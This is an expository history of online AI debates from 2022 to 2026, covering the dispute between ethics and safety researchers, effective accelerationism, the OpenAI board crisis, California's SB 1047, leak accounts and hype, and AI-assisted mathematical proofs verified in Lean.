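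Some of the evidence comes from safety advocates themselves. In 2022 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that some people working on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate problems. Genetic Literacy Project's *What future dangers might artificial intelligence introduce?* (2022) quotes him and adds that many people working on alignment regarded much of the ethics work at big companies as public relations. King published conciliatory letters to Gebru and Bender in *How to respond to the recent condemnations of the rationalist community*, telling Gebru, "I am saddened by those in my community who have treated you harshly."

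Häggström's own essay is somewhat condescending. He speculates that ethics researchers who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to make sense of a disaster that kills everyone equally. He cites a related July 2023 tweet by the safety researcher Andrew Critch, about people who believe that "if everyone dies from AI it will be more fair". But Critch was recalling conversations with AI professionals in general, so the tweet is poor evidence about ethics researchers.

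The two sides disagree partly about what counts as hostility. Safety advocates complained mainly of direct attacks, such as being told that their life's work was a distraction or a cover for eugenics. Ethics researchers complained mainly of being ignored or belittled by a better-funded movement with influence over ministers. Being ignored may damage a career as much as being attacked, though it leaves no insulting tweet to quote. Each side could therefore sincerely feel that the other was worse.

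Even for tweets alone, a collection of rude examples cannot show which camp was ruder. Researchers would have to list the accounts in each camp without regard to how polite they were, draw a random sample of their tweets mentioning the other camp, and have raters who couldn't see the account names distinguish criticism of an argument from contempt for a person. They would also have to consider how many people saw each tweet and whether anonymous supporters counted as members of a camp. Twitter's decision to end free data access, announced weeks before the pause letter, made such a study much harder.

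### Who works with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how often the two camps write papers together. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then classified each paper by its keywords and each author by their papers. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83 percent of collaborations stayed within one community. Chains of co-authors connected 17 percent of pairs from opposite sides within five steps, compared with about 22 percent when the researchers shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

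The division is real, but the study describes parts of it too dramatically. By its own keyword count, 51 percent of those 4,564 authors had published on both safety and ethics, so the two groups overlap heavily. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a tiny elite connects the two fields, because 58 percent of the shortest paths between them run through the best-connected 1 percent of authors. But the figure was still 53 percent with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration comes from the way co-authorship works in AI research generally, where a few people have a great many co-authors.

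Co-authorship is also not direct evidence of how people post. People usually write papers with colleagues who share their methods, so a specialist in reinforcement learning may never work with a scholar of employment discrimination, even if there is no ill will between them. Co-authors can also insult each other's friends on X.

### Attempts at reconciliation

Bristow and colleagues argue that traditional and social media overstate the conflict. People in both camps generally think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, and they support many of the same regulations. Many researchers combine views in ways that fit neither stereotype. But Bristow and colleagues also see real disagreements between the camps, about rogue AI and about whom to protect first. Safety advocates tend to ask what would protect the most people, including future ones, while ethics researchers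 start with those who already bear the heaviest burdens.

The paper recommends joint campaigns on particular issues. Several have taken place, including open letters on sexual deepfakes and on legal protection for independent researchers who test AI models. It also recommends testing disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did, and being a "surprising validator", someone who publicly agrees with the other side. Narayanan's post about distraction is an example.

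Bender rejected the idea that there was a rift to heal. In a July 2023 essay, excerpted on OODA Loop, she called talk of a "schism" ahistorical. Bristow and colleagues also quote her as writing that elites worry about extinction because AI will probably not hurt them until it has hurt "everyone else on the planet".

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers and found that the language of AI ethics and AI safety research had grown somewhat more alike, mainly because safety papers had come to resemble ethics papers. Both fields now study unreliable benchmarks, models that nobody can explain, and weak regulation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. They also warn that "shallow social-media exchanges" harden divisions and put off newcomers,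 though they did not study any posts.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a new body whose name combines the two concerns, has held two conferences. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at the second and pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Bender has not softened her criticism. In a February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026), she still put "AI" in quotation marks and described researching, developing and selling it as dehumanising. Her title slide gave a Bluesky address.

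## 2022 to 2024: accelerationists, the OpenAI board crisis and the California AI bill

While AI ethics researchers and safety advocates argued over which dangers mattered most, a group of engineers believed that fear of technology was the bigger problem. Early in the Covid pandemic, they began talking late at night on Spaces, Twitter's live audio feature. Many worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work, according to The New Atlantis' sympathetic history of the movement, *Tech Strikes Back*.

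In May 2022 one of them, posting as Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. The name was a jab at effective altruism, and he later admitted the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative post. Several users asked what e/acc was. Timnit Gebru called its followers "absolutely bonkers". Jezos later said he had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes", because colleagues at big companies had come to feel their work made them bad people.

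### The argument from physics

Two months after the announcement, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) gave the movement a theory based on physics. Free energy is energy that can do useful work, and entropy is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless. The physicist Jeremy England had proposed that matter with energy flowing through it can rearrange itself to absorb and use up more of that energy. Jezos and bayeslord concluded that the universe favours whatever captures free energy and turns it into entropy fastest. They argued that life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a capitalist economy better still, because it moves resources to whoever can use them. They said people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

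The authors cite a result in physics that compares the chance of a process running forwards with the chance of it running backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy produced, in suitable units. If σ is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This explains why eggs break and don't reassemble themselves. But the formula compares a process with its own reversal, and the argument requires a comparison between different futures. People also don't treat faster entropy production as a reason to start a forest fire, though a fire turns free energy into entropy much faster than the forest did.

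Even if the physics were right, it would not show what people ought to do. A reader commenting on *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let her die. It is also odd to urge people to assist a process that nobody can stop. Santiago Cortés noted in *E/acc rising* that the first e/acc manifesto said the engine of "technocapital" "cannot be stopped".

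The movement's case against regulation is stronger, and it doesn't depend on the physics. Jezos and bayeslord argued that regulators rely on crude models of an economy too complicated to predict, that a central authority fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt or misinformed, and that a market tries many things at once. They cited a theorem from evolutionary biology that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving descendants, so the theorem can't be used to judge whether the results are good for anyone. Trial and error also works best when people survive the errors, and safety advocates fear an error that would kill everyone.

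Those advocates had particular reason to worry about the sentence stating that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". The document predicted that minds would need non-biological bodies to reach the stars, and argued without evidence that unconscious machines would lose out to conscious ones. Bayeslord later insisted that e/acc supported work on making AI reliable. "However, we also want the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose," he added.

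### Tags, labels and a manifesto

Most people who came across e/acc on Twitter probably never read the theory. They saw jokes and the tag "e/acc" after people's names. Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and other technology investors and founders took an interest, and some of them added the tag to their profiles. A tag in a display name appears on every post, so it could advertise the movement whatever the post was about. In one post that Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reproduces, Jezos told people who claimed to be building an artificial god, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." Admirers found such posts funny, but one critic called the account "absolutely toxic for the AI discourse".

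Accelerationists called their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. Fortune (2023) described decels as people the movement thought were hindering progress, especially those who wanted to slow AI for safety reasons. Calling someone a "doomer" presented their estimate of risk as a personality trait. Fortune quoted the columnist Ezra Klein, who thought such "withering contempt" would turn people against growth. "Decel" has stayed in use, and 404 Media later applied it to President Trump in the headline *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead*.

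Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience in October 2023 with "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". He linked to two of e/acc's anonymous leaders, according to 404 Media, and named Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism. Prospect reported that his list of enemy ideas included "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", so he was targeting the ethics researchers as well as the safety advocates.

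The manifesto's most provocative claim was that slowing AI would cause deaths, and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". If AI will cure diseases, some people will die because of delay, but delay could also save lives by reducing the risk of disaster. About 60 million of the world's roughly eight billion people die each year. Suppose that getting advanced AI a year sooner would prevent all of those deaths. A year's delay would still save more lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Andreessen thought the danger was imaginary, so he saw no benefit from delay to weigh against the deaths it would cause. The argument therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which the accusation of murder doesn't address.

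### LeCun accuses the heads of the laboratories

Two weeks later, just before the British government's AI safety summit, Yann LeCun argued against the warnings on different grounds. On 29 October Max Tegmark asked him on X for "arguments rather than acronyms", and said LeCun could not refute the case for extinction risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". LeCun replied that the lobbyists were Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He accused them of attempting "regulatory capture", which means getting an industry's rules written in one's own favour. Futurism and other outlets reported LeCun's reply.

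His argument went roughly as follows:

1. Talk of extinction frightens governments into regulating AI research itself, as well as the products made with it.
2. Large companies can afford to comply. Small ones often cannot, and neither can people who release open models, which anyone may download and alter.
3. Open models disappear, and a few companies in the United States and China end up controlling AI "and hence control people's entire digital diet", in words that DailyAI quoted.

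LeCun thought this outcome would be a catastrophe and was far more likely than machines escaping control. NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim* quotes him as writing that people could build safe AI systems and keep them under control. He told Tegmark that Tegmark, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were "giving ammunition" to the lobbyists, but he did not accuse everyone of bad faith.

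Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this. He listed deepfakes and other present harms, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term problem of controlling very capable systems. He said he did not want to start discussing the control problem "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening". Hinton responded more sharply after Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that large companies were stoking fear of extinction to avoid competing with open models. Hinton wrote on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's theory. He also sarcastically suggested making nuclear weapons open source.

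Hinton's departure is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It does not refute LeCun's other point, that sincere warnings can serve companies' interests, as LeCun told him the same day. On 1 November LeCun clarified that governments could regulate products such as driver assistance but should not regulate research, least of all through "arbitrary limits on computation levels".

Altman's record gave the accusation against the three executives some support. In May he had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most powerful models, which is roughly what a company seeking regulatory capture would do. DailyAI wrongly reported that he and Hassabis had also backed the pause letter in March; they had signed only the extinction statement in May. LeCun had an interest too, since his employer, Meta, was giving away its Llama models. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears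 bleak AI future* argued that a researcher of his standing could work anywhere and was probably saying what he believed. According to The Decoder, LeCun later made the same accusation against Anthropic after it reported a cyberattack carried out largely by AI.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board gave no examples that day or in the days that followed. Greg Brockman, the company's president, announced on X that he was quitting. Users guessed at the reason for the dismissal, and anonymous accounts that posted supposed leaks easily attracted readers.

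OpenAI's staff used X to support Altman. On Saturday night he posted that he loved the OpenAI team, and employees shared the post with heart symbols. By Monday many were posting the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people." The posts let investors, journalists and the directors watch support for Altman grow by the hour. The employees had evidently coordinated the wording, but they posted under their own names and didn't hide that they were acting together.

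More than 700 of about 770 employees put more direct pressure on the board with a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, whose chief executive had announced on X that Altman and Brockman would be joining. Staff also had money at stake, because a planned sale of their shares valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman, but he signed the letter too and posted on Monday that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced on X that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

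Effective altruism got much of the blame. Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the movement, and many posts described the dismissal as a coup by doomers. Pirate Wires (2023), a technology publication, called the movement the "philosophical agent" of OpenAI's "near death experience". Prospect presented the crisis as an apparent clash between people who feared AI and people who wanted it sooner.

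Most of the evidence suggests that the board did not dismiss Altman over AI safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed as interim chief executive, posted during the crisis that it had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety". Shear had called for slower AI development, so he had no obvious reason to play down that motive. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, called on the board to resign. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

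Safety was still relevant, though. OpenAI's board had a duty to humanity rather than to investors, and directors who think a technology could be catastrophic have more reason to insist on honesty from the person building it. According to the employees' letter, the board had told executives that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent with the mission". Users shared that line as proof of fanaticism, and without an explanation from the board, they had little other evidence to consider.

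### Who was Beff Jezos?

Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* dates e/acc's arrival in the mainstream to Altman's removal and return. On 1 December, ten days after his return, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google and now ran Extropic, an AI hardware startup. Forbes had compared recordings of Jezos, who often spoke on Spaces, with recordings of Verdon's public talks.

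Pirate Wires called the Forbes story doxxing, the publication of someone's private details against their will. It argued that Verdon ran an early-stage start-up and had only about 50,000 followers on the account, and that he had given Forbes an interview under extreme distress. It also reported that Forbes editors had judged the story to be in the public interest.

There was a reasonable case for that judgement. Some of the richest investors in technology were promoting the account, and readers could now see that the man urging everyone to build AI faster had a company that stood to gain. But Forbes could have reported that Jezos ran an AI hardware start-up without naming him, although others might then have worked out who he was. The case against publication, apart from his own feelings, is that engineers with unpopular opinions may need pseudonyms to speak at all, including those who think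 their employers are reckless.

By the early hours of 3 December, Greenwich time, someone had proposed a Community Note on a post about the affair. The note accused Forbes of doxxing, which it defined as publishing "personally identifiable information" online without consent (Birdwatch Archive, 2023). That definition would cover almost any news story that names someone against their will. More than four hours later, the note still needed more ratings.

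### Three hours with Connor Leahy

Verdon soon agreed to debate Connor Leahy, one of e/acc's most outspoken opponents. Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and favoured strict limits on powerful AI. The podcast ML Street Talk released their debate on 3 February 2024 as *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer*. It ran for three hours with little interruption from the host.

The conversation opened with the question of whether governments should ban any technology at all. The two then discussed leaded petrol, which poisoned people for decades before governments banned it, and an imaginary device that could destroy the universe. Later they discussed whether to publish the designs of an F-16 fighter jet. Such questions are useful because anyone who accepts a single ban has given up the general principle that markets should decide and must explain why AI should be allowed, whereas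 a post can endorse acceleration without stating any limits.

Verdon and Leahy spent about ten minutes on the gap between "is" and "ought", the objection in the comment about the cancer patient. Verdon accepted that growth and the capture of free energy were not the only things he valued, which made his position more moderate than the founding text and harder to ridicule. He and Leahy also shared many assumptions about how powerful AI might become. They spent the most time, about 36 minutes, on institutions and regulation, where Verdon's worry about concentrated power has much in common with what safety advocates say about the companies.

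The improvement did not last on X. Leahy had said in the debate that societies limit competition by force if necessary, which is how any law works. Verdon afterwards accused him on X of calling for violence. Anyone who had heard the full three-hour debate could judge that accusation, but most people on X had not heard it.

### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest AI models test them and guard against "critical harms", such as mass deaths or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Many of the people in LeCun's October quarrel took the same sides again, with Hinton and Bengio supporting the bill and LeCun and Ng opposing it. Venture capital firms and start-up founders campaigned against it on X, where some alarming claims spread widely. Wiener amended the bill several times,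 so whether a claim was fair often depends on which version the writer had read.

| Claim on X | Bill as introduced, February 2024 | Bill as passed, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers could go to prison if someone misuses their model | Developers had to certify certain facts under penalty of perjury | No criminal penalties |
| Open models would need a "kill switch" for every copy | Developers had to be able to shut a model down, and the definition did not clearly exclude copies held by others | The duty covered only copies the developer controlled |
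| The bill would crush start-ups | It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or of similar expected performance, with no minimum cost | It covered models above that threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train, and altered versions that cost more than $10 million and used a great deal of computing |

The claim about prison was wrong even for the bill's first version. Perjury means stating something one knows to be false, so a developer who failed to foresee a misuse would not have committed it. Developers did have some reason to dislike swearing that a technology was safe when nobody knew how to test it properly.

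The claim about kill switches was a fair reading of loose drafting in February but was false by the summer. A better objection, which still applied after the amendments, was that the original developer of an open model could be liable for not taking reasonable care if someone downloaded the model, altered it cheaply and caused a disaster. That might have made companies such as Meta more reluctant to release their largest models. Because start-ups build on such models, the bill could have affected small companies without regulating them.

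Supporters also made mistakes. The first version of the bill had a clause on similar performance that could have covered much cheaper models as training methods improved, and the $100 million minimum came later. Yet supporters said from the start that the bill concerned only the very largest developers. They also made the arguably misleading claim that it merely held companies to safety promises they had already made. Those promises were voluntary, and the bill added outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and lawsuits by the state's attorney general.

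Under LeCun's theory of regulatory capture, the leading laboratories should have welcomed SB 1047, because strict rules would keep out competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The three companies' opposition counts against the simple version of the theory, though a company might oppose one law because it hopes to write a more convenient one. Elon Musk, who had his own AI company by then, posted on 26 August that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill.

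The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Opponents on X had warned for months that it would reach small developers, but Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

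## 2023 to 2026: hints, leaks and hype from inside AI companies

The fight over SB 1047 depended partly on how powerful the next models would be, and only the companies building them knew much about that. Outsiders looked for clues in what employees posted on X. Many of those posts hinted at undisclosed events or results, a practice known as vagueposting. An employee might write that nobody is ready for what is coming, or an executive might post a photograph of fruit, and thousands of people would try to work out what it meant.

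### "AGI has been achieved internally"

On 18 September 2023, Jimmy Apples, an anonymous account followed for its leaks about OpenAI, posted that "AGI has been achieved internally". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The post didn't name a company or give evidence, and most people didn't believe it, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*.

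About a week later, Sam Altman wrote the same sentence on Reddit. *Sam Altman teases AGI* (Cheung, 2023) noted that it was his first comment there in seven years. Users spread it on X, where some found it thrilling and others alarming. DailyAI reported that Altman then edited the comment to say that he was joking and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment".

The sentence worked because it was vague enough for readers to supply their own idea of AGI, and people differ widely about what would count. Altman himself later suggested that AGI might already have arrived with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"*. If AGI can arrive without most people noticing, nobody can prove that a company did not have it in 2023. An author can also easily disown a vague post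 by saying that readers supplied the meaning.

The attention a hint about AI gets depends more on who posts it than on what it says. The Algorithmic Bridge pointed out that nobody would have cared if its own writer had claimed AGI. A hint from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, reaches rivals, investors and possible recruits at once, because they all watch X. *How Elon Musk's X Shapes the AI Boom*, a 2026 column, describes the entire industry as "addicted to X". It reports that Altman teases products and shares "cryptic proclamations" there, and that start-ups arrange deals in private messages. X's ranking formula probably also helps cryptic posts spread, because they invite guesses and the formula has long given replies much more weight than likes.

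### The record of a leak account

Jimmy Apples had more credibility than most anonymous accounts because of its apparent record of accurate predictions. In late September, *Jimmy Apples, source of the rumor that OpenAI has achieved AGI internally* (Jorterder, 2023) called the account "a credible insider". Opace (2023), a company blog, called the account's predictions "eerily accurate" shortly after its owner deleted it, when readers could no longer check them.

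The table compares six claims made by or attributed to the account with what happened. A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers it learns in training. These are different from the weights in X's ranking formula.

| Claim | Outcome | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release date | Admirers say the account had the right date | Hard to check after the deletions |
| OpenAI had a model called Gobi | The Information, a technology publication, reported on Gobi months later | Hit |
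| GPT-5 finished training in October 2022, with 125 trillion parameters | OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 | Almost certainly false |
| Someone had achieved AGI "internally" by September 2023 | Altman said in January 2025 that OpenAI had not built it | No evidence, and no agreed test |
| GPT-4.5 might appear at the end of December 2023 | OpenAI released it on 27 February 2025 | Wrong by 14 months |
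| Meta planned to withhold the weights of its largest Llama 3 model | Meta released them in July 2024 | Wrong, unless Meta changed its plan |

These are only the claims that other people recorded, so they don't show how often the account was right. Gobi is the best evidence that the account's owner had some inside information, because a code name is hard to guess. But knowing one code name does not make someone a reliable source on whether a company has built AGI.

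A reader who replied to Jorterder said that the owner of the Jimmy Apples account deleted old posts every few months, leaving only third-party copies. The reader added that some of the remaining hits could come from a trick familiar from sports fans on Twitter, who post many predictions before a match and delete the wrong ones afterwards. Suppose an account makes twenty guesses, each with a 10 percent chance of coming true. On average two will come true, and the chance of at least one hit is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. If two come true and the owner deletes the other eighteen, a new follower sees two correct predictions out of two. Nobody has shown that Jimmy Apples did this deliberately, but with regular deletions, readers can't tell an honest record from a selected one. Even the AGI post survives mainly as "a screenshot of a screenshot", according to a trader on *Will it be public knowledge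 by EOY 2025*, a prediction market about the claim.

Vague wording also helps, as with the GPT-4.5 date, which was speculation, so the account's owner could say it had never been a prediction. The rumour still led some users to ask ChatGPT which model it was, and it answered "gpt-4.5-turbo". The Decoder got the same answer, but its article *Rumors say OpenAI could release GPT-4.5 in December* warned that the chatbot might have made it up.

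Jimmy Apples made a more specific claim about Meta on 22 May 2024, writing that the company hoped people would not notice its plan to keep the weights closed, and adding, "Don't let it slide." Analytics India Magazine treated this as news from an insider and wrote that "the predictions are coming true". The account later qualified its report of Meta's position with the words "apparently at the moment of this update", which The Decoder quoted. By late July Meta had released the weights, and thezvi was reviewing the model in *Llama Llama-3-405B?*. The leak might have embarrassed Meta into the release, but an admirer who defended the claim that way would have to count the account as right whatever Meta did.

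Rumours on X can also end up in news reports. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI would launch a model called Orion by December, citing an X post alongside anonymous sources. OpenAI denied it, according to Mindplex's *OpenAI denies rumors but confirms plans for new AI technology* (2024). Fortune (2025) reported that Orion was the internal name of GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, so the model was real but OpenAI's denial was accurate about the date.

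### Strawberries

In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning technology code-named Strawberry. In early August Altman posted a photograph of strawberries captioned "i love summer in the garden", according to DailyAI's *Why is the AI world ranting on about strawberries?* Within minutes @iruletheworldmo, an anonymous account decorated with strawberries, told readers they were "about to taste agi" and that "tonight, we evolve". The account had become active on 3 August and gained more than 14,000 followers in under a week, TechBriefly (2024) reported.

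Altman then replied to the account. Intelligencer's *The AI Guys Are Driving Themselves Mad* describes how this made an absurd scenario seem plausible to enthusiasts, some of whom wondered whether the account was an unreleased OpenAI model. Its owner had no inside information. The release dates it announced passed without a release, and the moderators of Reddit's r/singularity forum banned any mention of the account.

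Some of the same people next suspected that Lily Ashwood, who spoke unusually fluently in live audio discussions on X, was an AI. They tried to trick her into revealing it, analysed the background noise in her audio, and noticed that her name contained the letters of "Ilya", as in Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. OpenAI had just published a paper about proving who is human online, and Haynes, a marketing specialist who had followed the strawberry account, wrote that on reading it "suddenly everything made sense". Ashwood said she was a single mother from Massachusetts. She released a video making fun of the theory, which a few people took as further proof.

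Strawberry was a real model, which OpenAI released on 12 September as o1. *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) described it as able to perform "some human-like reasoning tasks". It was an important advance but not the end of the human era. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the company "just chose a random word" for the name (Willison, 2024), though many people had assumed it referred to a popular test in which chatbots miscounted the letter r in "strawberry".

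### "Twitter hype is out of control again"

In January 2025 the hints came from named employees. Stephen McAleer, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". He may have been joking, or may have meant that OpenAI now had a plan for building it.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer with a large following among AI researchers, tried to explain in a post why OpenAI's staff sounded so optimistic. In Branwen's theory, a reasoning model such as o1 works through hard problems, and its successful solutions become training data for a better model, which solves harder problems. Branwen suggested that OpenAI might therefore have "broken out" and be approaching AI that could automate AI research. The theory was a reasonable account of how such models might improve, but the evidence that OpenAI had reached that point was largely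 the mood of its employees on X. The post then fed rumours that the company had already built AGI.

On 17 January Brown complained of "vague AI hype" and said that OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence. Three days later Altman posted that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and that OpenAI had not built AGI and would not deploy it the next month. He asked followers to cut their expectations "100x". Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*, noted that earlier that month Altman had said on his blog that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. The two statements are consistent, since a company can know how to build something it hasn't built, but the blog post had helped raise the expectations he was now asking people to lower. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) contrasted Brown's caution with McAleer's post,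 which suggests that OpenAI staff had no single message to repeat.

GPT-5 followed in August. The evening before its launch, Altman posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon in *Star Wars*, without explanation. The model disappointed enthusiasts and critics alike, according to Garbage Day's *The AI boyfriend ticking time bomb*, and OpenAI had to bring back an older model that users missed. Hints can benefit a company, but they also carry some risk, because high expectations can make a decent product look like a failure.

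By 2026, rumours about new AI models spread by a regular route. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) traced it from "leo", a leaker with 34,000 followers, to "Chubby", an account with 130,000 that collects AI news, and then to investors and executives who add their own guesses. In August Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had finished training a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. AI news accounts spread this with siren emojis. Other users saw signs that Anthropic was testing a successor to its Fable 5 model. After an OpenAI employee posted about a coding product, some people used numerology to predict the release date of OpenAI's next model, Astra. "We all need to touch grass man," one of them wrote. Anthropic introduced Fable 5.2 in November, but AI companies are nearly always testing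 a new model, so a rumour of one that gives no date or description will usually come true.

### The Erdős problems

In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had identified solutions to ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and had made significant partial progress on eleven more. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which ones are still open, so people could check the claim.

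Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" that had "all been open for decades", in a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Sellke had described the problems' status on a website, but Weil's wording implied that no mathematician had solved them.

Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem. GPT-5 had found papers in which other mathematicians had already solved the ten problems. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode "embarrassing". Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*).

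The Decoder blamed the phrase "found solutions", which can mean working out an answer or finding one already published. It criticised Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, for using the phrase although he knew what GPT-5 had done. The ambiguity doesn't excuse Weil for calling the problems "previously unsolved", because their solutions had already been published. He may simply have misunderstood Sellke.

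Some critics went too far in the other direction. *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* (Olson, 2025) said that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". By Bloom's account, the model had supplied references, and it was people who credited it with the solutions. He called its ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough". Old proofs can be hard to find when their authors used different terms, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought such searches were the most immediate use of AI in mathematics.

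The false claim was quickly refuted because it referred to ten specific problems on a public list, and the person who kept the list was on X. The claim that "AGI has been achieved internally" was not specific enough for anyone to refute in this way.

### The proofs of 2026

A year later AI was solving much harder problems, and the companies published the proofs. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. According to its article *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI had held the proof for eight days and released it with a version in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step.

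On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof, also with a Lean version, that VP ≠ VNP, a problem related to P ≠ NP in computer science.

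Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, which would have been impossible, because a small program checks that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. People still need to confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the one mathematicians care about, and that the proof adds no extra assumptions. Both checks take little time compared with reading the proof, and a company's rivals can do them just as well as its supporters.

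Weil asked readers to accept a summary, while the later announcements came with something that outsiders could test. Differences in honesty between companies' staff don't explain this, because OpenAI made the mistaken claim of 2025 and also published two of the 2026 proofs.

A Lean proof would not have caught Weil's mistake, however, which was about who had solved the Erdős problems. The solutions may all have been correct, and finding the mistake took someone who knew the literature. There was little chance that everyone had overlooked an old proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also cannot show how much of the work an AI did, so readers depend on Alpöge's account. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge, who described guiding the approach until, near the end, "Claude far outpaced me".

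### Marketing or belief?

*Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) reported that many researchers regard company leaders' talk of imminent AGI as "marketing spin". *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) tied the rise of such talk to OpenAI's search for a way to make money. Intelligencer argued in September 2024 that cryptic staff posts and secrecy about products helped OpenAI because investors were growing more sceptical as GPT-4 aged and needed to hear that much bigger models were coming. The sociologist Alex Hanna, research director at DAIR, told KQED that AI hype depends on the fear of being left behind.

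People who gain from hinting at progress can also believe what they say. In March 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote that the year since GPT-4's release would prove "the slowest 12 months of AI progress for quite some time", according to Willison (2024). This was a plain forecast, and it has held up well. Vahid Kazemi, another employee, wrote that he thought OpenAI had already achieved AGI, but said in the same post that its models did not outperform every human at every task. Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI Employee Says They've "Already Achieved AGI"*, called this a "fairly massive caveat", though it let readers see that Kazemi was using an easier definition of AGI than most.

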